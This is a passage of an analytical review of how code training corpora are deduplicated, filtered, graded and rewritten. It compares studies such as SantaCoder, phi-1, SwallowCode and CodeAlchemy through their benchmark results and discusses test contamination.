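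But the script often keeps an outdated version, because it keeps whichever file in a group comes first in its input, whatever its date. In Chopra's runs, the current version survived for only 52% of files in the random sample and 40% in the mature projects. Keeping the newest file in each group raised both figures to 94% and barely enlarged the corpus. Lozhkov and colleagues' ranking would also keep the newest, since versions of one file come from the same repository and so tie on stars and forks.

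An old version of a file is a poor example for a model to learn from, because it lacks every later correction and may call functions the language has since removed, such as those in Python's urllib2. Chopra cites Jahanshahi and Mockus, who searched the original repositories and found later versions of 17% of The Stack v2's files. Roughly a sixth of these updates were bug fixes. Chopra did not train any models, so the effect of outdated files on the code a model writes is still unmeasured.

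Deduplication also fails to keep test answers out of the corpus. The SWE-bench benchmark asks a model to fix real bugs, and the correct fixes are in the projects' histories. Chopra traced 2,229 of these fixes and found their added lines in a median of 18 later versions of the files, or 24 with every branch included. Discarding the file that exactly matches the fix leaves all these later versions in place. Deduplication removes some of them but keeps one file per group of duplicates, and if it keeps the newest, that file probably contains the fix. Chopra's remedy is to search separately for the fixes in every version that reaches the corpus.

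How much to deduplicate also depends on what the model should learn. Old versions of a file are mostly redundant for a model that trains on whole files, but they are essential for training on edits. For edits, Chopra recommends keeping every version but training mainly on the changed lines. Similarly, most of the edit examples used to train StarCoder, the first large model trained on The Stack, included only a small window around each change.

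### What a corpus may lose with the copies

After deduplication, a function that thousands of programmers copied counts as much as one that nobody copied. If programmers tend to copy code that works, the number of copies is a sign of quality, and keeping only one copy discards that information. Choosing the copy with the most stars doesn't restore it, because the star count only determines which version remains.

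Removing duplicates may lose little information about which code is good, because much copying involves no judgement about the code, as when somebody forks an entire project. Huang and colleagues found copyright notices at the top of more than 15% of their files. Programmers usually reuse good code by calling it. Removing extra copies of a library leaves thousands of different programs that import the library, and a model can learn from these how people use it.

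Some developers now keep more than one copy of a duplicated file. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UltraData-Code*, kept about half of the files in each group of near-copies, ranked by stars. This step and the removal of some unsuitable files cut their 7.11 billion cleaned files to 3.98 billion, which implies that at least four-fifths of the files they compared had a near-copy. A file with a thousand copies still appears 500 times, so popular code still far outweighs code that nobody copied. The gains the paper reports come from later steps that select and rewrite files, so they are not evidence for keeping half of each group.

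A team at Tencent takes nearly the opposite approach. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they remove repeated passages within documents, and cut the most common passages hardest. Their rule builds on an accident of how developers process large corpora. A developer may split a corpus at random into N parts and, within each part, delete every passage that occurs more than once. Of a passage's C copies, the expected number that survive is

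C × (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

With 20 parts, the rule keeps on average 1.9 copies out of 2, 7.5 out of 20 and 0.6 out of 100. Wang and colleagues let developers choose N and made the rule stricter for long passages. In samples, they had found that the most repeated passages were mainly page templates, navigation menus and licence statements, while passages with only a few copies were more varied and more often useful. A model trained on a web corpus containing code improved on every benchmark they used. However, web pages and code repositories repeat different kinds of text, so the result may not apply to repeated code such as a popular sorting function.

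Hugging Face has left the decision about duplicates to the people who train the models. The full release of The Stack v3, which is more than 110 TB, lists every file in every repository and labels it with its group of duplicates. Developers can keep one copy, half of the copies or the newest, or they can use the number of copies to measure how widely programmers have reused the code.

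## Removing files judged to be poor: stars, comments, length and model scores

Removing a file that seems poor is riskier than removing a duplicate, because no other copy stays in the corpus. Researchers have chosen which files to discard based on the project's popularity, the share of comments, the file's length, the score a language model gives the file, and the file's measured effect on a model's test results.

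Any such filter shrinks the corpus, and whether it looks useful can depend on how long the researcher trains on what is left. Suppose a filter removes half of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, and one model trains on the full corpus while another trains on the filtered half. If each model trains on 200 billion tokens in total, the first goes through its corpus twice and the second goes through its corpus four times. This comparison tests which corpus makes better use of a fixed amount of computing power. If each model instead makes one pass over its own corpus, the second trains for half as long, and matching the first is a success because it uses half the computing power.

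### Popular projects and commented files

BigCode, the project that built The Stack, tested whether popular code makes better training data. In *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023), it trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Java, JavaScript and Python. It started with the 268 GB of code left after near-deduplication and some simple filtering rules, then applied four further filters one at a time.

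The first filter kept only files from repositories with at least five GitHub stars. The second kept files in which comments made up between 1% and 80% of the text, on the theory that good code is documented but files made up almost entirely of comments are usually poor. The third removed near-duplicates more strictly. The fourth dropped files with very few characters per token.

Every model trained on 118 billion tokens, so the steps were equal. The table gives pass@100 in percent.

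| Filter | Data removed (%) | HumanEval, Java | HumanEval, JavaScript | HumanEval, Python | MBPP, Java | MBPP, JavaScript | MBPP, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35 | 33 | 36 | 54 | 64 | 67 |
| Five or more stars | 69 | 30 | 30 | 31 | 49 | 59 | 63 |
| Share of comments | 20 | 35 | 35 | 38 | 52 | 65 | 69 |
| Stricter near-deduplication | 20 | 38 | 37 | 37 | 55 | 66 | 71 |
| Characters per token | 5 | 35 | 35 | 36 | 53 | 65 | 68 |

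The star filter lowered all six scores by three to five points. With a single attempt, the MBPP score in JavaScript also fell, from 25% to 19%. When the task was to restore one missing line of a function, the score in Java fell from 64% to 54%.

Stricter near-deduplication was the only filter that raised all six scores. The comment filter helped a little in Python and JavaScript but lowered the Java MBPP score by two points. Ben Allal and colleagues trained one model per filter, and the comment filter's effect is no bigger than the variation between Kocetkov and colleagues' repeated runs. The star filter's effect is more convincing because it lowered every score, though all the scores come from the same trained model.

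The star filter may have done poorly because it left so little data. At three to four characters per token, 118 billion tokens is between one and two passes over the full 268 GB, but about five passes over the 83 GB left after filtering. The model may have learned less from seeing the same files again.

Two findings count against blaming repeated passes over the data for the star-filtered model's poor results. Ben Allal and colleagues report that the model fell behind early in training, and it would not have finished its first pass until about a fifth of the way through. For the final SantaCoder model, they combined the comment filter with the stricter near-deduplication and doubled the training to 236 billion tokens, or roughly four passes through the corpus. Its HumanEval scores rose to 41% in Java, 47% in JavaScript and 49% in Python. Most of that gain must have come from the longer training,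 since no single filter had added more than four points. Several passes were evidently still useful when the corpus was varied enough.

Huang and colleagues later repeated the test with two models of 1.5 billion parameters, and the one trained on unfiltered code again did better. The star-filtered code was less diverse and easier to predict, so it gave a lower loss, but as in other cases the lower loss did not mean better programs.

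People star a project because the software interests them, and every file in the project gets the same count, whether it holds a clever algorithm or a list of settings. More than 40% of the files in BigCode's corpus came from repositories with no stars. Raising the threshold from five stars to ten would have removed only another 5% of the data, so most of what the filter discarded was code that hardly anyone had noticed. Much of that code is presumably homework, exercises and small personal scripts, which are unlikely to earn stars but closely resemble the problems in HumanEval. If so, the filter removed some of the most useful files for this test, which may explain why popular code was worse to learn from, though nobody has checked.

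On a different test, however, the star-filtered model did slightly better than the unfiltered one. Given a Python function's name and arguments, it wrote descriptions closer to the originals, as measured by BLEU score. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of Python in the filtered corpus (32% against 28%). Popular projects may also document their functions better.

### Long files

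Singh, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Brevity is the soul of wit* that the longest 2% of Python files in The Stack contain 20% of the tokens. The five longest files have about half a million tokens each. The longest is a list of names and phone numbers, and the fourth longest is a hangman game that repeats nearly the same "if" statement thousands of times.

One proposal is to sort the files by length and delete the longest first. A competing approach, embedding-based pruning, uses a small model to turn each file into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that similar files get similar numbers. It then groups the files into clusters and uses their positions to decide which to delete. The best earlier method, SCIP, deletes 16% of all files, taken from the smallest clusters, and another 4% that lie farthest from the centre of their cluster.

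SCIP's developers had tested it and several other methods by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 67 billion tokens of each pruned corpus. The unpruned model solved 25.0% of HumanEval and 33.4% of MBPP. SCIP raised the HumanEval score to 28.0% and left MBPP about the same at 33.0%. Deleting 20% of the files at random gave 24.0% and 31.9%. Three other embedding methods scored between 20.7% and 23.8% on HumanEval, below the unpruned model.

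Singh and colleagues argue that embeddings partly measure length. Short files crowd together in one small region, while long files are spread out, so a method that deletes outliers tends to delete long files. The token counts partly support this. The three methods that did worse than no pruning on both tests deleted 20% of the files but only 4% to 6% of the tokens, so they were mostly deleting short files. But the 20% of files that SCIP deleted held 24.6% of the tokens, which makes them only about a quarter longer than average. SCIP would have removed far more tokens if it had been picking out the longest files, so length can't be the whole reason that it beat the others.

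For their own test, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a general model with 7 billion parameters from Meta, on Python code only. They repeated the whole experiment on three random halves of the corpus to see how much the results varied, which few studies of this kind do. They removed 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, starting with the longest files, and trained every model for 16,000 steps of 1.3 million tokens. Because the number of steps was fixed, the number of passes through the data differed considerably between models, as these approximate figures show.

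| Tokens removed | Tokens left (billions) | Passes after 8,000 steps | Passes after 16,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 8.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

After one pass each over their data, the model trained on pruned data, with half the tokens removed, did as well as the model trained on the full data and used half the computing power. After 8,000 steps each, the model trained on pruned data scored 3.5 points higher on HumanEval and 1.5 points higher on MBPP, and it also beat SCIP. After 16,000 steps, the advantage was gone. By then it was on its fourth pass over the same short files, while the other model had just finished its second pass over twice as much code.

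Deleting the long files therefore helps a developer with a small computing budget but not one with a large budget. Singh and colleagues point out that the benefit might last longer with a larger source corpus, since a model could train for more steps before repeating any data. The benefit should end sooner for scarce languages. Deleting half of the public Python code still leaves plenty for a small training run, but a developer who deletes half of the public OCaml code will have to repeat the other half almost immediately.

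The 3.5 points may only show that training on short files prepares a model better for HumanEval, which asks for short functions. To check this, Singh and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out files, sorted by length. (Perplexity is a way of expressing the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.) The model trained on half the tokens, with no file longer than about 3,600 tokens, was generally worse at predicting long files. After about 10,000 steps it also began to get worse at files of every length, which means it was memorising its corpus.

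The objection is therefore at least partly right. Up to 8,000 steps, the heavily pruned model was best at predicting short files, which most resemble the benchmark. There is still good reason to remove the very longest files, because they are so repetitive that the unpruned model predicted them unusually well, and a model has little to learn from text it can already predict. But removing half of the tokens discards much more than phone lists. A file of 3,600 tokens has perhaps 350 lines, an ordinary length in a real project, and a model never trained on longer files is poorly prepared for repository tasks.

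Singh and colleagues tested fine-tuning and warn that long repetitive files might be useful in pretraining, by teaching a model to use earlier parts of the same text.

### Grades from a language model

Length and stars are easy to count, but neither has much to do with code quality. A language model can at least grade the code itself, though running a large one on billions of files is expensive. The usual solution is to grade a sample with a large model, then train a small model to predict those grades and run it on every file.

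Hugging Face used this approach for Stack-Edu, a filtered version of the StarCoder 2 training data. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded 500,000 pieces of code from 0 to 5 for educational value and structure. Hugging Face then trained a separate small classifier for each of 15 languages and kept files that scored at least 3. The table shows the sizes before and after filtering for six of these languages, as given in *SmolLM2* (2025).

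| Language | Before (billions of tokens) | After (billions of tokens) | Kept (%) | Share of corpus before (%) | Share of corpus after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 45.6 | 42.1 | 92 | 10.0 | 26.8 |
| Rust | 3.39 | 1.75 | 52 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Python | 50.6 | 21.8 | 43 | 11.1 | 13.9 |
| Ruby | 5.76 | 1.61 | 28 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| C++ | 69.7 | 16.0 | 23 | 15.3 | 10.2 |
| PHP | 44.9 | 9.07 | 20 | 9.9 | 5.8 |

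The Java classifier was probably lenient, since it is hard to believe that 92% of public Java is educational and only 23% of public C++ is. A quality filter that covers several languages also changes the language mixture unless someone corrects for it. Stack-Edu's filter nearly tripled Java's share of the corpus and cut C++'s by a third. If a model trained on Stack-Edu turned out better at Java than one trained on the raw data, a researcher could not tell whether better Java or more Java was the cause.

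As with stars, selecting files too narrowly by score seems to make models worse. For the open model *Olmo 3*, the developers sampled at random from the top 20% of Stack-Edu's score bands in each language, giving some files more weight than others. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that in short trial runs this worked better than either Stack-Edu's natural mixture or the top-scoring files alone.

ByteDance built a coding model around machine grading of its training files. *Seed-Coder* (2025) argues that rules written by programmers conflict with one another and take a lot of work to extend to new languages, and that even experts misjudge files. One of its examples is a tidy Python function that describes its purpose in full and prints a message for a given temperature. It prints "Freezing" only if the temperature is both below 0 and above 1, which is impossible. A rule that rewards comments and structure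 would keep this file.

The ByteDance team first removed duplicates and files with syntax errors, which shrank the raw data by about 98%. They then had DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a large general model, grade 222,066 files from 0 to 10 on readability (comments, naming, formatting), modularity (short functions with one purpose each), clarity (little repetition or leftover debugging code) and reusability (no errors, complete functionality, little hard-coded data). A file got zero if it was mostly settings or data, had almost no logic, or was generated by another program. The team trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to predict these grades, ran it on all the files, and deleted about the bottom 10%, which left about a trillion tokens in 89 languages.

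The small grader was off by 0.91 points on average in a test on 1,178 files, and it was poor at identifying files that deserved a zero. A more serious worry for scarce languages is that the 222,066 graded files came from only 21 languages. The grader had no examples in Rust, OCaml, Haskell, Elixir or any of the other 68 languages it was applied to, and the team reports its errors by grade but not by language. If it scored unfamiliar syntax as poor style, it would have removed good code from the languages that have the least of it.

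The team did catch a bias of this sort when it graded web pages. Online shops and documentation sites got high grades because their layout is neat, while discussion forums got low ones even though they contain valuable explanations. The team set a different threshold for each kind of site to correct this.

As evidence that the filter works, *Seed-Coder* compares benchmark scores during pretraining on the filtered data with scores on data that had passed only minimal rules. The filter removes so little that it adds only a little repetition. The main code stage ran for 4 trillion tokens, or about four passes over the filtered trillion, compared with about 3.6 passes over the unfiltered data if the deleted files were of average length. The finished 8-billion-parameter model did better than other open models of its size. But it was also trained on a trillion tokens of web text, went through a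 final stage on specially selected data, and was then fine-tuned, so its success can't be credited to the filter.

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-LLM*, ran a better-controlled test. They filtered data with a larger grader, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, using ByteDance's criteria, and compared this with filtering by ordinary rules when training a 3-billion-parameter model for 500 billion tokens. They kept data volume and compute equal, so the model trained on the graded data should not have seen more repetition than the other.

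With filtering, the HumanEval score rose from 54.43% to 54.70%, and MBPP from 42.40% to 45.80%. On EvalPlus, which adds many more tests to the HumanEval problems, the score fell slightly, from 48.58% to 48.39%. Qin and colleagues call the improvements consistent but modest, but "consistent" is generous because nearly all of the 1.16-point average gain came from MBPP, where the filtered model solved 17 more of the 500 problems. The other two scores showed no real change. All three tests are in Python, so the experiment can't show whether grading helps more in other languages.

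The result is less disappointing than it looks, because much of what a grader following ByteDance's instructions screens out is hardly a program, such as settings, tables of data and generated code, and simple rules already remove many of these files. The test doesn't show whether deleting working but badly written programs would make a difference. Qin and colleagues conclude that filtering alone may not be enough and that developers may have to improve the files. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* similarly criticizes Stack-Edu for discarding poor code instead of repairing it.

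Both teams still filter by stars. Qin and colleagues took code only from GitHub repositories with at least ten stars, and ByteDance required a hundred for the project histories it trained on. Neither team tested the effect of its threshold.

ByteDance's criteria are also largely about good practice, such as sensible names and short functions, which the hidden tests in HumanEval and MBPP don't measure.

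### Measuring which files help

All the filters so far guess at what a model will find useful. In principle a researcher can measure it. Take a partly trained model, record its loss on a set of test-like problems with solutions, train it for one step on a single file, and record the loss again. The drop is the file's influence:

influence of a file = loss before the step − loss after the step

A positive number means the file helped. Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection for Code Large Language Models*, applied this to code. They pretrained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tested it on seven sets of problems: HumanEval in Python, Java and C++; three other Python benchmarks (MBPP, DS-1000 for data science, and CrossCodeEval for completing code across files); and SQL database queries.

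Next the researchers ranked 20,000 new files, 2,000 in each of ten languages, by their measured influence. They continued training one copy of the model on the top 10,000 and another on the bottom 10,000. The two sets were the same size, so neither copy had more repetition. The copy trained on the top half generally did better, and the researchers ran the whole procedure five times to check.

This shows that influence separates more useful files from less useful ones. However, the researchers didn't train a third copy on randomly chosen files, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from good files helping and how much from bad files hurting. They also measured loss on problems from the benchmarks they later used for testing, including most of HumanEval, so they were selecting files that help a model with those same problems.

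A file's influence depends heavily on the task. Files that helped with HumanEval in Python tended to help with HumanEval in Java too, with correlations above 0.5 among the three versions of HumanEval. But files that helped with HumanEval tended to hurt on DS-1000, even though DS-1000 also uses Python (its correlations with the three versions were −0.11, −0.38 and −0.26). Influence also changes as the model learns. The ranking of files after 100 billion tokens had a correlation of only 0.26 with the ranking after 20 billion, compared with 0.69 for the ranking after 80 billion. The most harmful files changed rank the least, so these results support deleting the worst files more than trying to pick the best.

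Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the same files for educational value from 1 to 5, but the grades were a poor guide to a file's influence, meaning its effect on these benchmarks after a single step of training. On average, influence fell slightly as the grade rose from 1 to 4, although in Java higher grades did go with higher influence. Perplexity was no better a guide. This measurement might miss the benefit of files that help a model learn good habits over a long training run.

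Files in the language of the test were no better on average than files in other languages. For HumanEval in C++, the C++ files had the lowest average influence of the ten languages, slightly below zero. Their influence also varied the most, and they included some of the most helpful and most harmful files. The same was true of Python files on HumanEval in Python and of SQL files on the SQL benchmark.

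Xing and colleagues conclude that adding more code in the target language is inefficient and that choosing the right code matters more. Their result is the clearest evidence in these studies for quality over size within a language, but it's easy to read too much into it, because their model had already trained on 100 billion tokens of code and they measured the effect of one extra file. A model that had seen no C++ would surely learn more from C++ files than from Markdown.

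Measuring the influence of every file in a corpus would take too much computation, because each file needs a training step and a round of tests. Xing and colleagues tried the same shortcut as the graders. They measured 20,000 files, trained a small model to predict influence from the text, and used it to choose the next 20 billion tokens, repeating this until the main model had trained on 100 billion. They trained a second model on the same number of tokens chosen at random. The model trained on selected data did not score significantly better than the second model on any benchmark, because the small model's predictions were poor. Their correlation with measured influence never rose above 0.17, even when the small model was trained on 80,000 measured files. Xing and colleagues suggest using the full measurement only for fine-tuning, where datasets are small enough to test every file.

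## Small textbook corpora and rewritten code: from phi-1 to CodeAlchemy

Besides filtering existing code, a developer can have a language model write new training files or repair the poor files that a filter would delete. Both methods have produced large gains on HumanEval from small corpora, but in both cases the model doing the writing had been trained on a very large corpus.

### How Microsoft built the phi-1 corpus

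The strongest early evidence for quality over size came from Microsoft Research's *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It introduced phi-1, a Python model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on about 7 billion distinct tokens. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem, and 55.5% of MBPP. SantaCoder, a model of similar size, was trained on 236 billion tokens and solved 14.0% of HumanEval. StarCoder, with twelve times as many parameters as phi-1, was trained on a trillion tokens and solved 33.6%.

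Gunasekar and colleagues looked through random files from The Stack and judged many of them useless to a learner. Some depended on other files, some only defined constants or configured buttons, and some buried a good algorithm in a long, undocumented function. They wanted a corpus that was clear, self-contained and balanced, like a good textbook.

About 6 billion of the tokens were still real material from The Stack and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. GPT-4 graded about 100,000 samples for their educational value to a student learning basic coding, and a small classifier trained on those grades then selected the 6 billion tokens from the full 35 billion.

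GPT-3.5 wrote the rest, which included just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks that mix explanation with short programs, and about 880,000 exercises (180 million tokens). Each exercise gives a function's name and description, followed by a solution. A model tends to give similar answers when it gets the same request many times, so the researchers varied the topic and intended reader of the textbooks and the names of the functions in the exercises. They withheld other details for commercial reasons, so nobody else can repeat the experiment exactly.

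In pretraining, the model made about eight passes over the filtered code and the textbooks, a little over 50 billion tokens in all. At that point it solved 29% of HumanEval. Seven hours of fine-tuning on the exercises raised this to 50.6%.

Smaller versions, with 350 million parameters, show what each part of the corpus contributed. With unfiltered files, the score stalled at 12.2% even after about 200 billion tokens. With filtered files, it reached 17.7% after about 76 billion. Adding the textbooks that the paper's title refers to raised it by 2.4 points to 20.1%, and fine-tuning on the exercises raised it by about 25 points to 45%.

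The gain from the filter lasted through about a dozen passes over the same 6 billion tokens, whereas the gain Singh and colleagues got from deleting long files had disappeared by the fourth pass. One possible reason is that GPT-4 favoured files suitable for beginners, which are also the files most like HumanEval.

### Did the exercises resemble the test?

The 880,000 short Python exercises have the same form as HumanEval's 164 problems and probably cover most of what a set that size could test. The obvious objection is that phi-1 was trained on problems like the ones used to evaluate it.

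Gunasekar and colleagues looked for runs of 13 words that appeared in both sets and found four matches, all coincidental. This is weak evidence that the sets share no problems, because such searches often miss reworded ones. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that training CodeLlama 7B, a coding model from Meta, on reworded HumanEval problems raised its score from 32.9% to 67.7%.

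Their other check was much stricter. They compared each exercise with the HumanEval problems by program structure, ignoring names and comments, and by code embeddings. They deleted every close match and fine-tuned the model again on the rest. With the loosest definition of "close", this removed 354,000 exercises, or 40% of the set. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | phi-1 without the similar exercises | StarCoder |
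|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a close match among the exercises | 116 | 59.5 | 52.6 | 45.7 |
| With no close match | 48 | 29.2 | 27.1 | 31.2 |
| All | 164 | 50.6 | 45.1 | 41.5 |

(StarCoder's 41.5% is higher than the figure above because the researchers gave it a helpful prompt.)

The retrained model kept most of its score, so near-copies of the test can't explain the whole result. But its lead over StarCoder shrank from 15 problems to 6, which Gunasekar and colleagues overstate by calling it a large margin. All of phi-1's advantage came from problems that resembled its exercises. On the 48 problems that resembled none of them, StarCoder solved 15, phi-1 solved 14 and the retrained phi-1 solved 13.

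The result still has value. All three models did better on the problems with a close match, which are probably the more conventional ones, and a course ought to cover conventional problems. Matching StarCoder on the rest is also impressive for a model a twelfth of its size, although StarCoder had to learn many languages besides Python.

A separate team that had not seen the exercises also wrote 50 deliberately odd problems, and GPT-4 graded the solutions. phi-1 scored 52% on these and 51% on HumanEval, while StarCoder scored 51% and 34%. Gunasekar and colleagues report that the new problems rank the models in the same order as HumanEval, but the 350-million-parameter version of phi-1 beat StarCoder by 11 points on HumanEval and lost to it by 6 on the new problems. Fine-tuning on the exercises still taught phi-1 something general, since it raised the model's score on the new problems from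 37% to 52%.

In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Cohere found the same problem in another synthetic dataset. They point out that there are only so many short, self-contained programming exercises, so a large synthetic set may include most of them. When they added a popular set of this kind to one model's fine-tuning data, the model's HumanEval score rose by 9%, but its score on 161 newly written, harder problems did not change.

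HumanEval therefore exaggerated phi-1's general ability, probably by a lot. The comparison with StarCoder on unfamiliar problems is the better measure, and there 7 billion well-chosen tokens did about as much for Python as a trillion ordinary tokens in many languages. phi-1 was still weaker in other ways, as it knew little about less common libraries and did much worse when a request contained grammatical mistakes.

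Experiments with its successor, phi-1.5, showed that real text is still useful alongside synthetic textbooks. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), a model trained only on filtered web data solved 17.2% of HumanEval problems, one trained on synthetic textbooks solved 34.1%, and one trained on both solved 41.4%.

### SwallowCode: repairing files instead of deleting them

A corpus written from scratch is hard to make varied, because somebody has to think of all the topics. Rewriting avoids this problem because a language model improves real files, and the variety comes from the programmers who wrote them. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* describes how a team in Tokyo used this method to build SwallowCode, a corpus of 16.1 billion tokens of Python.

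The team began with about 41 million Python files from The Stack v2 and put them through four stages:

- It deleted files that did not compile under Python 3.10, which removed 9.7% of them.
- It ran pylint, a program that checks Python for errors and poor style, and deleted files that scored below 7 out of 10. This removed another 34.3%. Files consisting mostly of comments lost marks.
- Meta's Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each remaining file to follow Google's Python style guide, with descriptive names, type annotations, documentation and short functions.
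- The same model then rewrote the result so that it did not depend on other files, used efficient algorithms, and was not trivial. If a file only printed a constant, for example, the model had to turn it into something instructive.

The team tried to do both rewrites at once, but Llama ignored some of the 19 instructions.

To measure each stage, the team continued the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B on 50 billion tokens, of which 8 billion were Python and the rest mostly Japanese and English text. Only the Python changed between runs, and no run used the same file twice. Corpus size in tokens was therefore equal, which makes this a fair test of quality. The table gives pass@1 in percent. (HumanEval+ is the version with extra tests.)

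| Python files used | HumanEval | Gain from the stage | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.9 | – | 31.4 |
| Compile without errors | 37.9 | +1.0 | 31.1 |
| Pass the style checker | 39.5 | +1.6 | 33.2 |
| Rewritten for style | 48.6 | +9.1 | 41.1 |
| Rewritten to stand alone | 54.0 | +5.4 | 48.1 |

Rewriting added 14.5 points on HumanEval and filtering added 2.6. The filtering gains are no larger than the fluctuations between successive checkpoints of a single run, so they may be partly noise, but the rewriting gains are far too large to be explained that way. SwallowCode also beat Stack-Edu by 10.3 points when training started from Qwen2-7B instead of Llama.

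The team also compared rewriting with grading. Llama-3.3-70B graded the files that had passed the style checker, using the same style criteria as the first rewrite, and the team kept those with a grade of at least 6. The model trained on them scored 39.5%, no better than without the grading. The machine-graded Stack-Edu did no better than unfiltered code (37.0%). Grading took about 19,500 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip and the first rewrite about 23,700, so rewriting took 22% more computing time, but it improved the results far more. Training took much less time, about 1,600 hours for each 50-billion-token run.

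Two of the team's results suggest that part of the gain came from a change of style. In one, half of the Python was rewritten for style and the other half only filtered. The score was 41.2%, a gain less than a fifth as large as the gain from rewriting everything. If the model had mainly learned new algorithms from the rewritten files, half of them should have produced a larger gain.

The first rewrite also cut the score on MBPP by about ten points. MBPP's tests call functions by unconventional names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`. A model trained on tidy code names the function `is_power_of_two`, so the tests fail. The team concluded that MBPP was a bad test and dropped it. That is reasonable, but a programmer working on an untidy project would also want the model to use the name they asked for.

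Only 0.46% of a sample of 100,000 rewritten files had syntax errors, but the team did not report running the programs to see whether they still worked. All the experiments were in Python. The team expects the method to work for any language with a syntax checker and a style checker, but lacked the resources to test this.

Other developers have adopted the idea. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia rewrote all its raw Python with Qwen3 32B, using SwallowCode's instructions and some of its own, and found that this improved code generation. Nvidia also used the model to translate every Python file into C++. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) similarly found that synthetic code usefully complements raw code, especially for smaller models, and the Mellum2 corpus includes both.

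### CodeAlchemy: rewriting in 15 languages

The widest test so far of synthetic code in pretraining is *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026), from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. It uses files from three public corpora in 15 languages, including Java, Python, Rust, Swift, SQL and the document format Markdown. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b graded a sample of the files from 0 to 10, and a small model trained on those grades scored the rest.

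They then had gpt-oss-20b rewrite 45.7 million files, concentrating on grades 4 to 6, where they saw the most room for improvement. Each rewrite added documentation, error handling and unit tests, and replaced dependencies on other files where possible. This produced 112 billion tokens.

The other four parts of the corpus are new material based on real files:

| Part | What the model produced | Tokens (billions) |
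|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | Problems in the style of well-known benchmarks, in 7 languages | 13 |
| CodeDev | Requests a developer might make about a file, with answers | 207 |
| CodeDialogue | Longer conversations that continue those requests | 150 |
| CodeTrace | Programs with a record of what happened when they ran | 7.4 |

The total is about 500 billion tokens, plus 350 billion tokens of the model's reasoning. Gupta and colleagues ran the CodeQA solutions and discarded the ones that failed, about 28%. For CodeTrace they ran each program three times and kept the 1.3 million of 4 million that behaved the same way each time.

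They tested these data by continuing the pretraining of a 3-billion-parameter model already trained on 12 trillion tokens. Once files were rewritten, their original quality again made little difference. After 10 billion tokens of Python, the model trained on rewritten low-graded files solved 36.6% of HumanEval, compared with 38.4% for rewritten better files. Without rewriting, the better files gave only 29.9%, less than the rewritten low-graded files that a filter would have deleted.

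But the code that graders prefer doesn't always train the better model. Three language models acting as judges preferred CodeAlchemy's rewritten Python to Nvidia's in about 94% of comparisons. Yet the model trained on Nvidia's version solved 48.2% of HumanEval and 64.0% of MBPP, while the one trained on CodeAlchemy's solved 34.1% and 5.6%. CodeAlchemy's MBPP score was so low because gpt-oss-20b had corrected the unconventional names, the same problem that lowered SwallowCode's score.

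Weaker rewriting models avoided this. When Google's Gemma 3 4B rewrote the Python, a model trained on the result solved 38.4% of HumanEval and 63.0% of MBPP. Gupta and colleagues think a less capable model leaves more of the original variety in place. The judges rated its rewrites as less correct, which would matter to anyone who hopes a model will copy good practice, but this did not lower the trained model's benchmark scores.

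Repeating uniform data also hurt performance. After about five passes over the rewritten files, the model scored 35.4% on HumanEval, down from 40.9% after 100 billion tokens. One pass over a varied mixture with about the same total number of tokens gave 46.3%. The best-known figure for CodeAlchemy, 83.5%, was measured after further fine-tuning on 5 million Python tasks. The same fine-tuning brought a model pretrained on raw code to 76.8%, so the mixture accounts for about seven points of that score.

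### Which languages gained

Gupta and colleagues published scores for only six of the 15 languages. The table compares three models after each had trained on 100 billion tokens. The mixture is 20% raw code, 20% rewritten code and 60% new material. Scores are pass@1 in percent, on HumanEval for Python and on MultiPL-E for the others. The file counts come from Stack-Edu, one of the three source corpora.

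| Language | Files (millions) | Raw code only | Rewritten code only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 5.9 | 20.7 | 3.7 | 33.3 |
| Python | 4.3 | 28.7 | 40.9 | 40.2 |
| JavaScript | 2.4 | 26.1 | 7.1 | 52.0 |
| C++ | 2.4 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 44.3 |
| Bash | 1.2 | 9.7 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Go | 0.8 | 74.7 | 63.5 | 73.7 |

Rewriting alone raised the score in Python and lowered it in every other language. Gupta and colleagues don't explain why. The rewritten files all include unit tests and long documentation, so perhaps the model went on to write tests after the function and spoiled a correct answer, but that is a guess. The large gains in Java, JavaScript and C++ must have come mostly from the new material. CodeQA alone, at 10 billion tokens, brought JavaScript to 40.2%, but its problems imitate the benchmarks, so the question about phi-1's exercises applies here too.

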